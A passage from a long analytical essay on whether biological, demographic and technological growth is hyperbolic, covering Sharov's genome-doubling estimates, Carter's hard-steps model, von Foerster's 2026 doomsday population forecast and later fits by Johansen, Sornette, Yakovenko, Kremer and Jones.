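| Prokaryotes (cells without nuclei) | 3.5 | 500,000 | – |
| Eukaryotes (cells with nuclei) | 2.05 | 2.9 million | 570 |
| Worms | 1.0 | 73 million | 230 |
| Fish | 0.5 | 130 million | 570 |
| Mammals | 0.125 | 480 million | 200 |

Sharov fitted a straight line to the logarithms, with an R² of 0.97. The functional genome grew 7.8-fold per billion years, doubling about every 340 million years. When he varied the two oldest points within their uncertainty, the doubling time ranged from about 250 to 450 million years. Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, give a doubling time of 376 million years. They attribute the growth to feedback within the genome. A gene that improves DNA copying protects all the others, a longer genome has more genes to duplicate and modify, and an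 organism with more kinds of cell has more uses for new genes.

This is exponential growth, so at face value it is evidence against a single accelerating curve. The separate doubling times don't show a steady acceleration either, since they fall, rise and fall again. Sharov and Gordon see hints of faster than exponential growth because they estimate doubling times of 756 million years in bacteria and 1,080 million in archaea, the other main group of prokaryotes. But that suggests the growth rate jumped when eukaryotes appeared, which is closer to a change of growth mode than to a hyperbola.

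Sharov and Gordon extended the line backwards to a single base pair, which it reaches 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. Because the Earth is only 4.5 billion years old, they conclude that life began elsewhere and arrived here as bacterial spores. The growth rate may instead have varied, as two reviewers argued in reports published with Sharov's paper. Eugene Koonin objected that only one of the five points represents prokaryotes, although they were the only life on Earth for 1.5 to 2 billion years, and that there is no evidence that their largest genomes grew in that time. He thought an early burst of growth, a long stasis and a second burst were more likely. Chris Adami said that major reorganisations, such as the move to many-celled bodies, probably changed the growth rate, so a piecewise exponential would be more reasonable.

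The data points are uncertain. No genomes survive from 3.5 billion years ago, so Sharov used the smallest genomes of living prokaryotes and eukaryotes, which belong to parasites, as stand-ins for the earliest ones. His figure for mammals assumes that about 15% of the genome is functional. He left out plants, partly because their functional genomes grew more slowly than those of vertebrates and he wanted to follow the fastest lineages.

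Errors in the dates also bias the estimate, as Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2013) point out in *Life After Earth*. Random dating errors flatten the fitted line, so the true growth rate is higher than estimated and the origin of life more recent. For a typical error of 500 million years, they calculate that the slope should be 14% steeper. The corrected line still reaches one base pair about 8.7 billion years ago, but its 95% prediction interval, which is wide because the fit uses only five points, now includes an origin 4.5 billion years ago.

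The doubling time depends heavily on the choice of data. *The tectonic cause of mass extinctions and the genomic contribution to biodiversification* (2012) fits an exponential to average genome sizes in seven groups, the oldest of which arose 560 million years ago. Its doubling time is about 178 million years, roughly half of Sharov's. Extended back to 3.8 billion years ago, the curve gives a genome of several hundred base pairs, so life could have begun on Earth. In *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends*, Juckett (2026) extrapolated seven features, including genome size, gene number and cell mass, and got an average starting date of 8.6 billion years ago. He calls the analysis speculative. It can't test for acceleration because it assumes that the logarithm of complexity grows linearly.

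### Why the record can rise without a drive

Sharov tracks the most complex group of each era, and this maximum can rise even if nothing pushes evolution towards complexity. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made this argument in his book *Full House* (1996). Life had to begin near the minimum complexity at which an organism can survive. From there lineages could become more complex but hardly any simpler. So even if evolution simplified lineages as often as it complicated them, the maximum would still tend to rise over time. Most organisms would stay near the minimum, as bacteria have.

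Suppose that many lineages start at the minimum genome size, and that in every period each one's genome doubles or halves at random but never falls below the minimum. A typical lineage is about 10 doublings above the minimum after 100 periods and about 20 after 400, because the distance grows with the square root of time. The largest genome among L independent lineages after n periods is roughly √(2·n·log L) doublings above the minimum. If L is fixed, this record grows more slowly over time. If L grows exponentially, log L is proportional to n, so the record rises by a steady number of doublings per period and the largest genome grows exponentially. Random changes in multiplying lineages can therefore produce the same straight line that Sharov attributes to feedback between genes.

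In *Mechanisms of Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (1994), the biologist Daniel McShea worked out how to tell the two explanations apart. He calls a trend passive if it comes from lineages spreading away from a boundary, and driven if lineages are more likely to gain complexity than lose it. A driven trend should raise the minimum complexity as well as the maximum, and descendants far from the boundary should usually be more complex than their ancestors. When McShea compared the backbones of ancestral and descendant mammals, he found no general bias towards greater complexity. The survival of very simple bacteria is also consistent with a passive trend. Sharov's five groups can't settle which explanation is right for genomes, because they are not ancestors and descendants of one another.

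### Rare steps in a fixed window

Using the dates of major transitions avoids having to measure complexity, although someone still has to choose the transitions. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed a model that predicts a different pattern from an accumulation point. He noticed that humans appeared after a substantial part of the Sun's lifetime had passed, even though evolution and stellar physics have no obvious reason to run on similar timescales. Carter inferred that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet remains habitable, and that we see an exception because observers exist only where it evolved in time.

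In the model, observers require n steps in a fixed order, and once step i becomes possible it happens at a constant rate λ_i per year. A step is "hard" if its expected wait, 1/λ_i, is much longer than the habitable window T. The probability that all n steps happen within the window is about

λ_1·λ_2·…·λ_n·T^n/n!

which is tiny. For any particular set of dates in the right order, the probability density is close to λ_1·λ_2·…·λ_n, and this doesn't depend on the dates. So if all the steps do happen in time, every ordered set of dates is about equally likely, as if someone had scattered n points at random over the window. On average they divide it into n + 1 equal parts. With five hard steps and a window of 5.5 billion years, each part averages about 0.9 billion years, including the time left after the last step. The difficulty of the steps makes almost no difference. A step with an expected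 wait of a trillion years takes no longer, when it succeeds in time, than one with an expected wait of 100 billion.

In Panov's list, by contrast, each gap is shorter than the one before by a factor of about 2.67, so the first of four gaps is 19 times as long as the fourth. The two patterns are hard to tell apart with only a few events, because Carter's gaps are equal only on average, and long and short gaps are equally likely to come in any order. Three such gaps would shrink in sequence by chance one time in six, and four would do so one time in 24. The dates are also uncertain. Sharov's dates for prokaryotes, eukaryotes and worms, followed by humans at the present, give gaps of 1.45, 1.05 and 1 billion years, which look even. Replacing his date for worms with Juckett's date for the first invertebrates, 0.6 billion years ago, changes the gaps to 1.45, 1.45 and 0.6 billion years.

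Carter's model covers only hard steps. Easy steps happen soon after they become possible, so a burst of them could follow the last hard step. Farming was probably an easy step, since people in several parts of the world developed it independently within a few thousand years. If biological transitions came at long, irregular intervals and technology then developed rapidly, a single hyperbola fitted to the whole history would misdescribe both periods.

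Daniel Mills and three colleagues argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) that there may have been no hard steps. Supporters of the model point to transitions that seem to have happened only once, such as the origin of eukaryotes. Mills and his colleagues reply that other lineages may have made the same transition and left no survivors, or that the first lineage to make it may have prevented others from doing so. They attribute the timing of such transitions to changes in the environment. Animals, for example, could not spread until there was enough oxygen, and humans could not have appeared much earlier than they did because the atmosphere took billions of years to become suitable.

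If that is right, the gaps between transitions mostly reflect how fast the Earth's surface changed. Photosynthetic microbes produced the oxygen, so some transitions did help make later ones possible, and a single curve needs that sort of feedback. But the proposal gives no reason for the gaps to shrink by a regular factor, and slow geochemical changes can't set the pace of technologies that spread within decades.

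### A common unit for life and technology

Sharov and Gordon connect their genome curve to technology by changing the unit. The human functional genome is no longer than a mouse's, so they turn to the brain size of hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, which doubled every 3.2 million years. They then use the number of Chinese characters, which doubled every 825 years, and finally patents and scientific publications, with doubling times of 25 and 15 years. These figures suggest a huge acceleration, but each new unit takes over after the previous one has stopped showing the growth they are interested in, and each was growing fast in the period they used. The number of letters in the English alphabet would have shown no growth for centuries. Sharov and Gordon don't expect a singularity. They think the complexity of civilisation will keep doubling about every 20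 years, much as the genome kept a stable doubling time for billions of years.

Statisticians can convert between two price indices by comparing them over a period that both cover, but nobody has a similar way to decide how many base pairs a Chinese character is worth. Juckett tries to avoid the problem by defining the complexity of a feature with value x as a·ln(x) + b, which has no units, and applies the same approach to genes and transistors. However, a and b are unknown, and without a we can't tell how much a doubling of transistors counts relative to a doubling of genes.

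DNA and computers both store information, but a useful measure of their complexity would have to account for what the information does, not only how much there is. A base pair can hold two bits, so the mammalian genome in Sharov's table comes to about 120 megabytes. An ordinary phone stores hundreds of times as much, but few people would call it hundreds of times as complex as a mouse. Sharov says that for DNA, a measure of function would mean weighting each nucleotide by its effect on fitness, and those data don't exist. Designs and software would need a comparable weighting on the same scale.

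Marine genera and the milestone lists both follow hyperbolas, but this doesn't help show that biological evolution has sped up, because the hyperbolas describe different quantities. The number of marine genera grows hyperbolically, as does the human population. In the milestone lists, only the rate of new events does, and the total number of events rises logarithmically. Bellina and colleagues warn against a similar confusion between milestones and population.

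Diversity has the most natural counterpart in technology, since we can count kinds of device much as we count kinds of animal. Bellina and colleagues find that the number of United States patents has grown exponentially since about 1860. The number of distinct technology codes in the patent records, which is closer to a count of kinds, grew only linearly up to 1980, so by this measure technology wasn't accelerating. However, those codes depend on how patent officials classify inventions, just as genera depend on the judgement of taxonomists.

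## World population and the forecast for 13 November 2026

Human population avoids the problem of finding a common unit, because one person counts the same in any century. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*, made the population forecast for Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

### The cooperation argument

Most models of the time assumed that crowding slows growth, because members of a denser population compete harder for food. This leads to a logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes fairly well. Von Foerster and colleagues thought this assumption might be wrong for a species that can communicate. People can form coalitions, and in the limit a whole population resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition protects its members better, so the growth rate should rise with the number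 of people, N. They assumed the rate was proportional to N^(1/k), which is the hyperbolic law with B = 1/k.

They then searched the literature and found 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. A least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent k is 0.990 ± 0.009, so B is very close to 1, and the typical error of the formula is about 7%.

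The fit gave a date of 2026.87, which falls in the middle of November 2026. A hundredth of a year is almost four days, so any day from the 12th to the 16th would have matched. The 13th was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the population biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact date a joke and points out that the fitted date had an error of plus or minus five and a half years.

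Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date using the same equation and the evidence of their own time. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The formula gives absurd results when extended far enough into the past, even though these shrinking errors make it look like a law whose constant people were measuring ever more precisely. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, which, as they noted, is far longer than the age of the universe.

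### When the population fell behind

The table compares the formula's value at the middle of each year with the actual population. The dates for three, four, five and six billion people come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001).

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Actual compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% above |
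| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 12% above |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 6% above |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4% above |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 11% below |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 72% below |

For three decades, the forecast was if anything too low. Demographers had attacked it in letters to *Science*, one of which called it "manifestly absurd", according to an article by the historian Alan MacEachern that SciTechDaily (2026) republished. Yet it predicted population in the 1970s and 1980s better than most of them did. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists two follow-ups in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987).

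MacEachern dates the forecast's failure to about 1993, halfway between the paper's publication and its doomsday date. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says that population was still above the forecast at the halfway point, which he places in 1994. They hardly disagree, because the forecast and actual populations were both about 5.6 billion around the end of 1993.

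The growth rate had fallen below the formula's about twenty years earlier. Population grew by 2.1% a year between 1960 and 1974, while the formula implied 1.7%. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by 1.7% a year, while the formula implied 2.2%. Because of the faster growth in the first period, the total did not fall below the formula's until 1993, so a comparison of totals alone would have suggested in 1987 that the law still held. Johansen and Sornette put the peak growth rate at 2.1% in 1970, while IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* gives 2.3% in 1963. On either figure, growth began to slow within a decade of the paper.

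### A description mistaken for a law

The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the forecast in *Science* shortly before the date, in an essay called "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". He accepts that the mathematics was sound and that hyperbolic growth beat conventional projections in the 1960s and 1970s. He argues that the mistake was to treat temporary demographic conditions as a universal law. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes his example of an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolates the growth of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers. The observer would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

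Birchenall also calculates that if the world's population shrank at Japan's present rate of 0.77% a year, the last people would be gone on 5 May 3108. A steady loss of 0.77% would still leave about two million people by then, so the date must involve some further assumption. He doesn't believe this forecast either, and he extends the warning to predictions about technology and AI, where rapid progress now need not mean that growth will keep accelerating forever.

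A formula that matches the figures it covers still needs a reason to hold outside them before it counts as a law, and here the reason was weak from the start. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, argues in the Tiroler Tageszeitung article *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that the formula could never have worked as a forecast because human fertility has a biological limit. He thinks growth accelerated mainly because fewer children died, and child mortality can't fall below zero.

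The formula gives a growth rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which comes to 1.5% in 1960, 2.7% in 1990 and 16% in 2020. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the world's people, so if each of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. The formula exceeds even this rough biological limit from late 2022. People chose to have fewer children long before growth could have reached that limit. Ediev nevertheless thinks the historical fit may reflect a real feedback, in which more people produce more knowledge and the knowledge helps more people survive.

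It isn't clear that von Foerster believed the forecast himself. He and his two co-authors proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism like a thermostat that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, complains in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that Birchenall overlooks the paper's humour. Rocha says von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to assume fixed conditions and to urge people to limit growth before the planet did it for them. Von Foerster and his co-authors defended their equation firmly against the critics, but they could defend its fit to past data without expecting the extrapolation to come true.

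The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, which is roughly what the paper in *Science* recommended. The paper's warning seems unlikely to have contributed to this change. IBTimes UK attributes the fall in fertility to contraception, women's education and employment, and the growth of cities, none of which depended on the paper. In other cases, such as acid rain and the ozone layer, warnings do seem to have helped prevent what they predicted. Researchers discussed these cases at a meeting in Vienna on 13 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026).

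### A later date from the same series

By 2001, population growth had been slowing for three decades. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette still concluded that population and economic indices were heading for a singularity in 2052 ± 10. They used United Nations population figures from year 0 to the late 1990s, an estimate of world output over the same period, and six stock indices, the longest of which began in 1790.

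Johansen and Sornette found that a direct fit could not settle the date, because many different combinations of date and exponent matched the data almost equally well. If N = K/(t* − t)^k, the growth rate is k divided by the time remaining until t*. If the data fix that rate at about 1.5% a year, moving t* ten years later raises k by 0.15. So they first assumed a date and then measured the exponent. For a world stock index, assumed dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060 gave exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. For the Dow Jones index of American shares, the exponents were 0.68, 0.77 and 0.86.

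To narrow the date down, Johansen and Sornette added oscillations to the curve, each shorter than the last by a factor of about 2.8 as t* approaches. The new curve reduced the typical error for population by almost three quarters. But it had seven adjustable parameters, fitted to only 18 or 19 points, the earliest of which are estimates from statistical models. The next table shows the population fits, with the exponents written as positive numbers.

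| Fit | Data end in | Date t* | Exponent k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1958 | 2027 | 0.99 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with oscillations | 1970 | 2034 | 1.20 |
| The same | 1980 | 2043 | 1.25 |
| The same | 1990 | 2043 | 1.24 |
| The same | 1998 | 2056 | 1.39 |
| The same, with an estimate for 1999 | 1999 | 2062 | 1.46 |
| Johansen and Sornette, no oscillations | late 1990s | 2078 | 1.9 |

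Johansen and Sornette set aside the 1970 result as inconsistent with the others and used the range of the remaining fits with oscillations, 2043 to 2062, as their uncertainty. But these fits share most of their data, and the predicted date moves later as new data are added. Adding the years from 1970 to 1999 made it 28 years later, as one would expect once growth was no longer hyperbolic.

The agreement with the economic series is also less striking than it sounds, because Johansen and Sornette fitted the hyperbola to population itself but to the logarithm of output and share prices. A quantity whose logarithm grows hyperbolically grows far faster than a hyperbola, so similar exponents do not mean that population and share prices followed the same law. For the Dow Jones, three fits whose errors differ by less than 0.3% put the singularity in 2046, 2053 and 2067. Their preferred fit, 2053,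 implied that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020. The index first closed above 36,000 in late 2021 and above 40,000 in 2024.

Neither expected anything to become infinite. They read the date as the centre of a transition to a new regime, which friction and the finite size of the Earth would smooth out, and they counted the slowdown since 1970 as its beginning. They note that 1970 is only about 80 years before the critical date, or 4% of the two millennia they studied. But 80 years is longer than the half-century that remained until 2052 when they wrote. If growth can start slowing that early, the date is a poor guide to when anything will happen.

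### Plotting one over the population

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, uses a simpler way to look for a singularity. When k is 1, the hyperbola is N = C/(t* − t), where C is a constant. Turning both sides upside down gives

1/N = (t* − t)/C

which is a straight line that reaches zero at t*. A plot of 1/N against time therefore shows hyperbolic growth as a falling straight line, and anyone can read off the date by extending it with a ruler. Under exponential growth 1/N falls along a curve that flattens out and never touches zero.

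The method works even with a few points. The last column of the table below gives the year in which a straight line through each row and the row above it would reach zero.

| Year | Population, billions | 1/N, per billion | Line reaches zero in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 1 | 1.000 | – |
| 1927 | 2 | 0.500 | 2050 |
| 1960 | 3 | 0.333 | 2026 |
| 1974 | 4 | 0.250 | 2016 |
| 1987 | 5 | 0.200 | 2039 |
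| 1999 | 6 | 0.167 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 8.06 | 0.124 | 2093 |

The line through 1927 and 1960 happens to give exactly 2026. Population then grew faster than the hyperbola for a while, but since 1974 the projected date has moved later by more than one year each year. It would move more slowly under exponential growth, so the growth rate must have been falling.

### Two regimes and two singularities

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, applied the method to estimates that go back to 10,000 BCE, when there were about 4.5 million people. Until about 3000 BCE the population grew almost exponentially, by a factor of 2.7 every 2,800 years, which means it doubled about every 1,900 years. (His abstract gives 2,080 years for the first figure, but only 2,800 is consistent with the other constants he reports.)

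Growth then slowly became faster than exponential. Yakovenko describes it with

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

so the growth rate has a constant part, 1/T, and a part that rises with population, N/C. While N is small the first part dominates and growth is nearly exponential. With T at 2,800 years the two parts are equal at 0.39 billion people, a level that his curve reaches in 1191. After that growth looks more and more hyperbolic, with a singularity in the year 3130. One equation with one set of constants covers everything up to about 1700, so the early exponential period is not a separate regime.

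The constants change around 1700. The line on the 1/N plot becomes about four times as steep, and the singularity moves from 3130 to 2030. The old path would have led to about 0.8 billion people today, a tenth of the actual number. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The two fitted curves cross in 1693, at 0.58 billion people, which is surprisingly early for this explanation, since coal and steam transformed even Britain only later in the 18th century. However, the crossing point of two smooth curves may not mark when the change happened.

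His other evidence for fossil fuels is that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population between 1700 and 2000, by 17.7 parts per million for each extra billion people. Any two quantities that grow hyperbolically towards the same date are proportional, apart from a constant, so the match can't show which one drove the other or whether something else drove both.

Yakovenko's regimes explain how von Foerster's group could describe past population well and still fail to predict its future. Population followed one hyperbolic path before 1700 and a different one afterwards, and it has left both without reaching a singularity. Someone who fitted the first path in 1650 would have estimated a t* eleven centuries later than that of the second path, and could not have predicted the change from the curve alone. Growth can also slow. Birchenall's observer in 200 BCE would have expected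 too many people because growth slowed after the Neolithic, which Yakovenko's smooth curve does not show.

The second path fits the data less clearly than it appears to in Yakovenko's plot. He says that population departed from the straight line after 2000, but his line already gives about 6.4 billion people for 1990, a fifth more than the actual population. The error is barely visible because he plots the inverse of population, on an axis that starts at about 1.7 per billion in 1700. He argues for k = 1 partly by citing exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 from Johansen and Sornette as results for population, but these seem to be their results for the world stock index.

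### A peak in 2030 or in the 2080s

Because 1/N cannot cross zero, Yakovenko bends the line away from the axis just before it gets there. He borrows the formula from quantum physics, where it describes energy levels that approach each other without meeting. Close to the singularity it gives

N = C/√((t* − t)² + τ²)

where τ is a cutoff time, which he fits as 32 years. Far from t* this is the old hyperbola, but at t* the population reaches a maximum of C/τ instead of infinity. His forecast is therefore a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. He suggests that the human life span sets the cutoff, because a process that depends on births and deaths can't speed up indefinitely. In his formula the growth time, which is one divided by the growth rate, never falls below 2τ, or 64 years.

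The formula's minimum growth time of 64 years limits growth to about 1.6% a year, with the peak around 1998. The actual rate peaked at over 2% about thirty years earlier, so the growth time has been shorter than the formula allows. Like the 1960 forecast, the formula fits the population totals well but the growth rate poorly.

The predicted peak also looks wrong. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that the population is now about 8.3 billion, already above the predicted maximum. It is still growing by more than 0.8% a year, while Yakovenko's curve implies about 0.3% for late 2026 and zero in 2030. In its 2024 projections, reported by IBTimes UK, the United Nations expects the population to grow until the mid-2080s, reach roughly 10.3 billion, and fall slightly by the end of the century. Its demographers use data on ages, births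 and deaths in each country, so they account for the many young adults who have yet to have children.

Yakovenko replies that the United Nations has been moving its projected population peak earlier and that a delay of a decade or two would not change his main findings. His peak date of 2030 is roughly compatible with the low scenario in the UN's 2022 report, but his forecast differs from the central projection by more than five decades and two billion people.

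His formula also makes the decline mirror the rise, so the population falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. At the current rate of about 60 million deaths a year, about 1.9 billion people would die over 32 years, fewer than the predicted fall of 2.4 billion. Deaths will increase as the population ages, but the predicted fall would still require births to almost stop or mortality to rise sharply.

The earlier record does not require that symmetry. Sergei Kapitza, whose historical periods Panov adopted for his list of milestones, proposed a different cutoff in 1996. He applied it to the yearly increase instead of the population, so the same hyperbolic past leads to a plateau with no decline. Yakovenko rejects this version because it requires the yearly increase to peak at the singularity date, and the actual increase had already peaked by about 2000. That objection is fair, but it applies only to Kapitza's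 curve. Many other curves could follow the same hyperbola until the twentieth century and then level off or decline slowly.

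## Why more people and more ideas can give faster-than-exponential growth

Von Foerster's group attributed the hyperbolic law to cooperation between people but offered no economic mechanism. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) derives the same law from two older ideas: more people make more inventions, and inventions determine how many people the land can feed.

### From inventors to population growth

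The model starts with farming on a fixed amount of land. Output is

Y = A·N^(1−m)

where A is the level of technology, N is population and m is land's share of output, a number between 0 and 1. Doubling the number of workers less than doubles the harvest, because they share the same land. Output per head is A/N^m, so it rises with technology and falls with crowding.

Kremer then adopts an assumption from Thomas Malthus. Population grows when output per head is above some level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. In the simplest version the adjustment is instant, so output per head stays at ȳ and

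N = (A/ȳ)^(1/m)

Kremer considers 1/3 a generous value for m. With that value, population N is proportional to A³, where A is the level of technology, so a 1% improvement in technology raises population by about 3%. In general, the growth rate of population equals the growth rate of technology divided by m.

The last step concerns invention. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and everyone can use the result. If each invention raises A by the same percentage, technology grows at the rate q·N, where q measures inventiveness per person. Dividing by m gives the growth rate of population, (q/m)·N, and therefore

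dN/dt = (q/m)·N²

Twice as many people have twice as many ideas a year, and each idea raises the number of people the land can feed by the same percentage. Doubling the population therefore doubles its percentage growth rate, which is the hyperbolic law with B = 1.

N includes everyone whose inventions eventually reach a country, even after a long delay, so large countries won't necessarily grow faster than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but can use the inventions of at least as many people as Zaire can.

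### What the model assumes

The result follows if people share ideas, more people find more ideas, each idea improves technology by the same percentage, and technology limits population.

The assumption that people share ideas is the easiest to defend. One farmer's use of the plough doesn't stop another from using it, and inventing it takes the same effort however many people use it. Economists call such goods nonrival. Ideas travelled slowly, but iron tools, the use of fire and the domestication of the dog had thousands of years to spread.

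The assumption that invention rises in proportion to population is less obvious. Ancient Greece, Song China and Renaissance Italy were far more inventive than one would expect from their populations. Kremer accepts that institutions matter a great deal over short periods, but expects the differences between them to average out over long ones. He also considers that poor people may have less opportunity to invent. Extra people could then reduce the total number of inventions by making everyone poorer, but with m at a third, this would require each person's inventiveness to rise faster than the cube of income. In any case, if income per head stays at ȳ in the long run, the effect does not alter the long-run relationship.

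The Malthusian premise fits most of the record before 1800. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) notes that living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years, although technology and population rose a lot. The premise implies that better land or tools made societies more crowded but not richer for long. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tests this across countries and finds that in 1500 population was denser where land and technology were more productive, while income per head differed little. However, the assumption that population adjusts instantly is too strong. English incomes rose after the Black Death, and repeated plagues kept the population from recovering for about a century.

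The equal-percentage premise has the weakest support, and much of the later theory of growth comes from relaxing it.

### Testing growth against population

Kremer first tested the model on estimates of world population from a million years ago to 1990, divided into 37 periods. He regressed the growth rate in each period on the population at its start. If technology improved independently of population, the slope would be zero. He found that each additional billion people was associated with 0.524 percentage points more growth a year, with a standard error of 0.026. The fitted line passes almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and R² is 0.92. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

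For the distant past, the fit is worse than it sounds. The table uses Kremer's data, and the last column is calculated from them. If growth is proportional to population, that column should be constant.

| Start of period | Population, millions | Growth, % a year | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | 0.125 | 0.0003 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045 | 1.1 |
| 4000 BCE | 7 | 0.069 | 9.9 |
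| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.139 | 2.8 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056 | 0.3 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.249 | 0.6 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.831 | 0.5 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.015 | 0.7 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.810 | 0.4 |

The values in the column are fairly steady from the year 1 onwards, but the value for 4000 BCE is almost twenty times the regression slope. This barely affects the regression, because the predicted growth rate of 0.004% and the actual rate of 0.069% differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. So the test supports proportional growth over the last two thousand years, but only a general acceleration before then. Kremer suggests that the settlement of new land and biological evolution may have added to early growth.

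Bad data could also explain the early figures. Before 200 BCE they come from archaeology and anthropology, and the sources disagree widely. For 4000 BCE, Kremer's main series gives 7 million people and another gives 86.5 million. He points out that random errors would hide the relationship he is looking for, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too high, so small populations appear to grow fast. The problem would be more serious if the scholars who compiled the estimates had assumed that growth accelerated. Kremer thinks his main source reflects the opposite view, that population jumps after a great invention and then levels off.

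When he estimated the exponent from the data, he got values of B between 0.91 and 1.43, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included those after 1960. At a given growth rate, the time left until the singularity is more than one and a half times as long with the lowest estimate as with the highest.

### Regions that lost contact

A better test would compare isolated populations with different numbers of inventors. Kremer found a case close to this in the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, when rising seas flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If all four regions began with the same technology and population density, the largest had the most inventors and should have advanced fastest.

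| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set q/m) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The ranking by technology around 1500 matches the ranking by size. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. Tasmanians had also lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which is even smaller, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. If size made no difference, the four larger regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and all five would do so one time in 120.

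That is suggestive, but there are only four or five regions in the sample, and they differed in more than size. The Old World had most of the large animals that people could domesticate, so its lead may be due as much to wildlife as to the number of inventors. The order by density alone is also uncertain, since the range for Tasmania extends well above the figure for Australia. Kremer replies that more than half of Australia is desert. He also had to treat sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World, although there was little contact across the Sahara.

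The model's densities, shown in the last column, are less accurate than its ranking. It puts the Americas at less than a sixth of their actual density, even though Kremer used a low estimate of the American population. To match the Old World, he needed a value of q/m more than six times the slope of his regression. With that value, the Old World's 407 million people would have been growing by about 1.4% a year in 1500, compared with a world rate of 0.25%, and their number would have become infinite around 1573. Kremer calls his assumptions heroic and says the model is very sensitive to its starting conditions. The natural experiment is evidence that small, isolated populations advance slowly, but it is poor evidence for the exact exponent.

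*Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes extremely slow technical progress for almost all of the 200,000 years that modern humans have existed. In Kremer's model, the small population explains this slow progress, so there is no need to assume that early people were less inventive.

### When ideas get harder to find

The economist Charles Jones objected that Kremer's equation for technology makes the wrong prediction for the twentieth century. The number of people rose after the Second World War, but productivity growth was constant or falling. His more general equation is

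dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

where A is again technology and L is the number of people doing research. The constant δ is the efficiency of research. The exponent λ shows how much extra researchers add. If λ is below 1, doubling their number less than doubles the output of ideas, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β shows how much harder it becomes to improve technology by a given percentage as technology advances. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ·L^λ·A^(−β), so with β above zero the same researchers achieve a smaller percentage gain each year. With β = 0 and λ = 1, the equation is Kremer's.

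What happens next depends on L:

| Research workforce | Growth rate of technology | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | falls as A^(−β) | slower than exponential |
| Grows at a steady rate n | settles at λ·n/β | exponential |
| Proportional to A^k | proportional to A^(kλ−β) | hyperbolic if kλ is greater than β |

With a fixed workforce, each doubling of technology takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If β is 1, doublings might take 20, 40 and 80 years, so the growth rate falls towards zero but never reaches it.

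The second row is the standard case of semi-endogenous growth, the theory in which ideas get harder to find and lasting growth requires a growing research workforce. The growth rate stays constant only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, which makes that rate λ·n/β. Better laboratories or a larger share of people in research raise the level of technology permanently but raise its growth rate only temporarily.

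Hyperbolic growth requires the last row, where better technology produces more researchers. Kremer's Malthusian world has this feedback. Population is proportional to A^(1/m), so with m at a third and a constant share of people inventing things, k is 3. In terms of population, the feedback exponent becomes

B = λ − m·β

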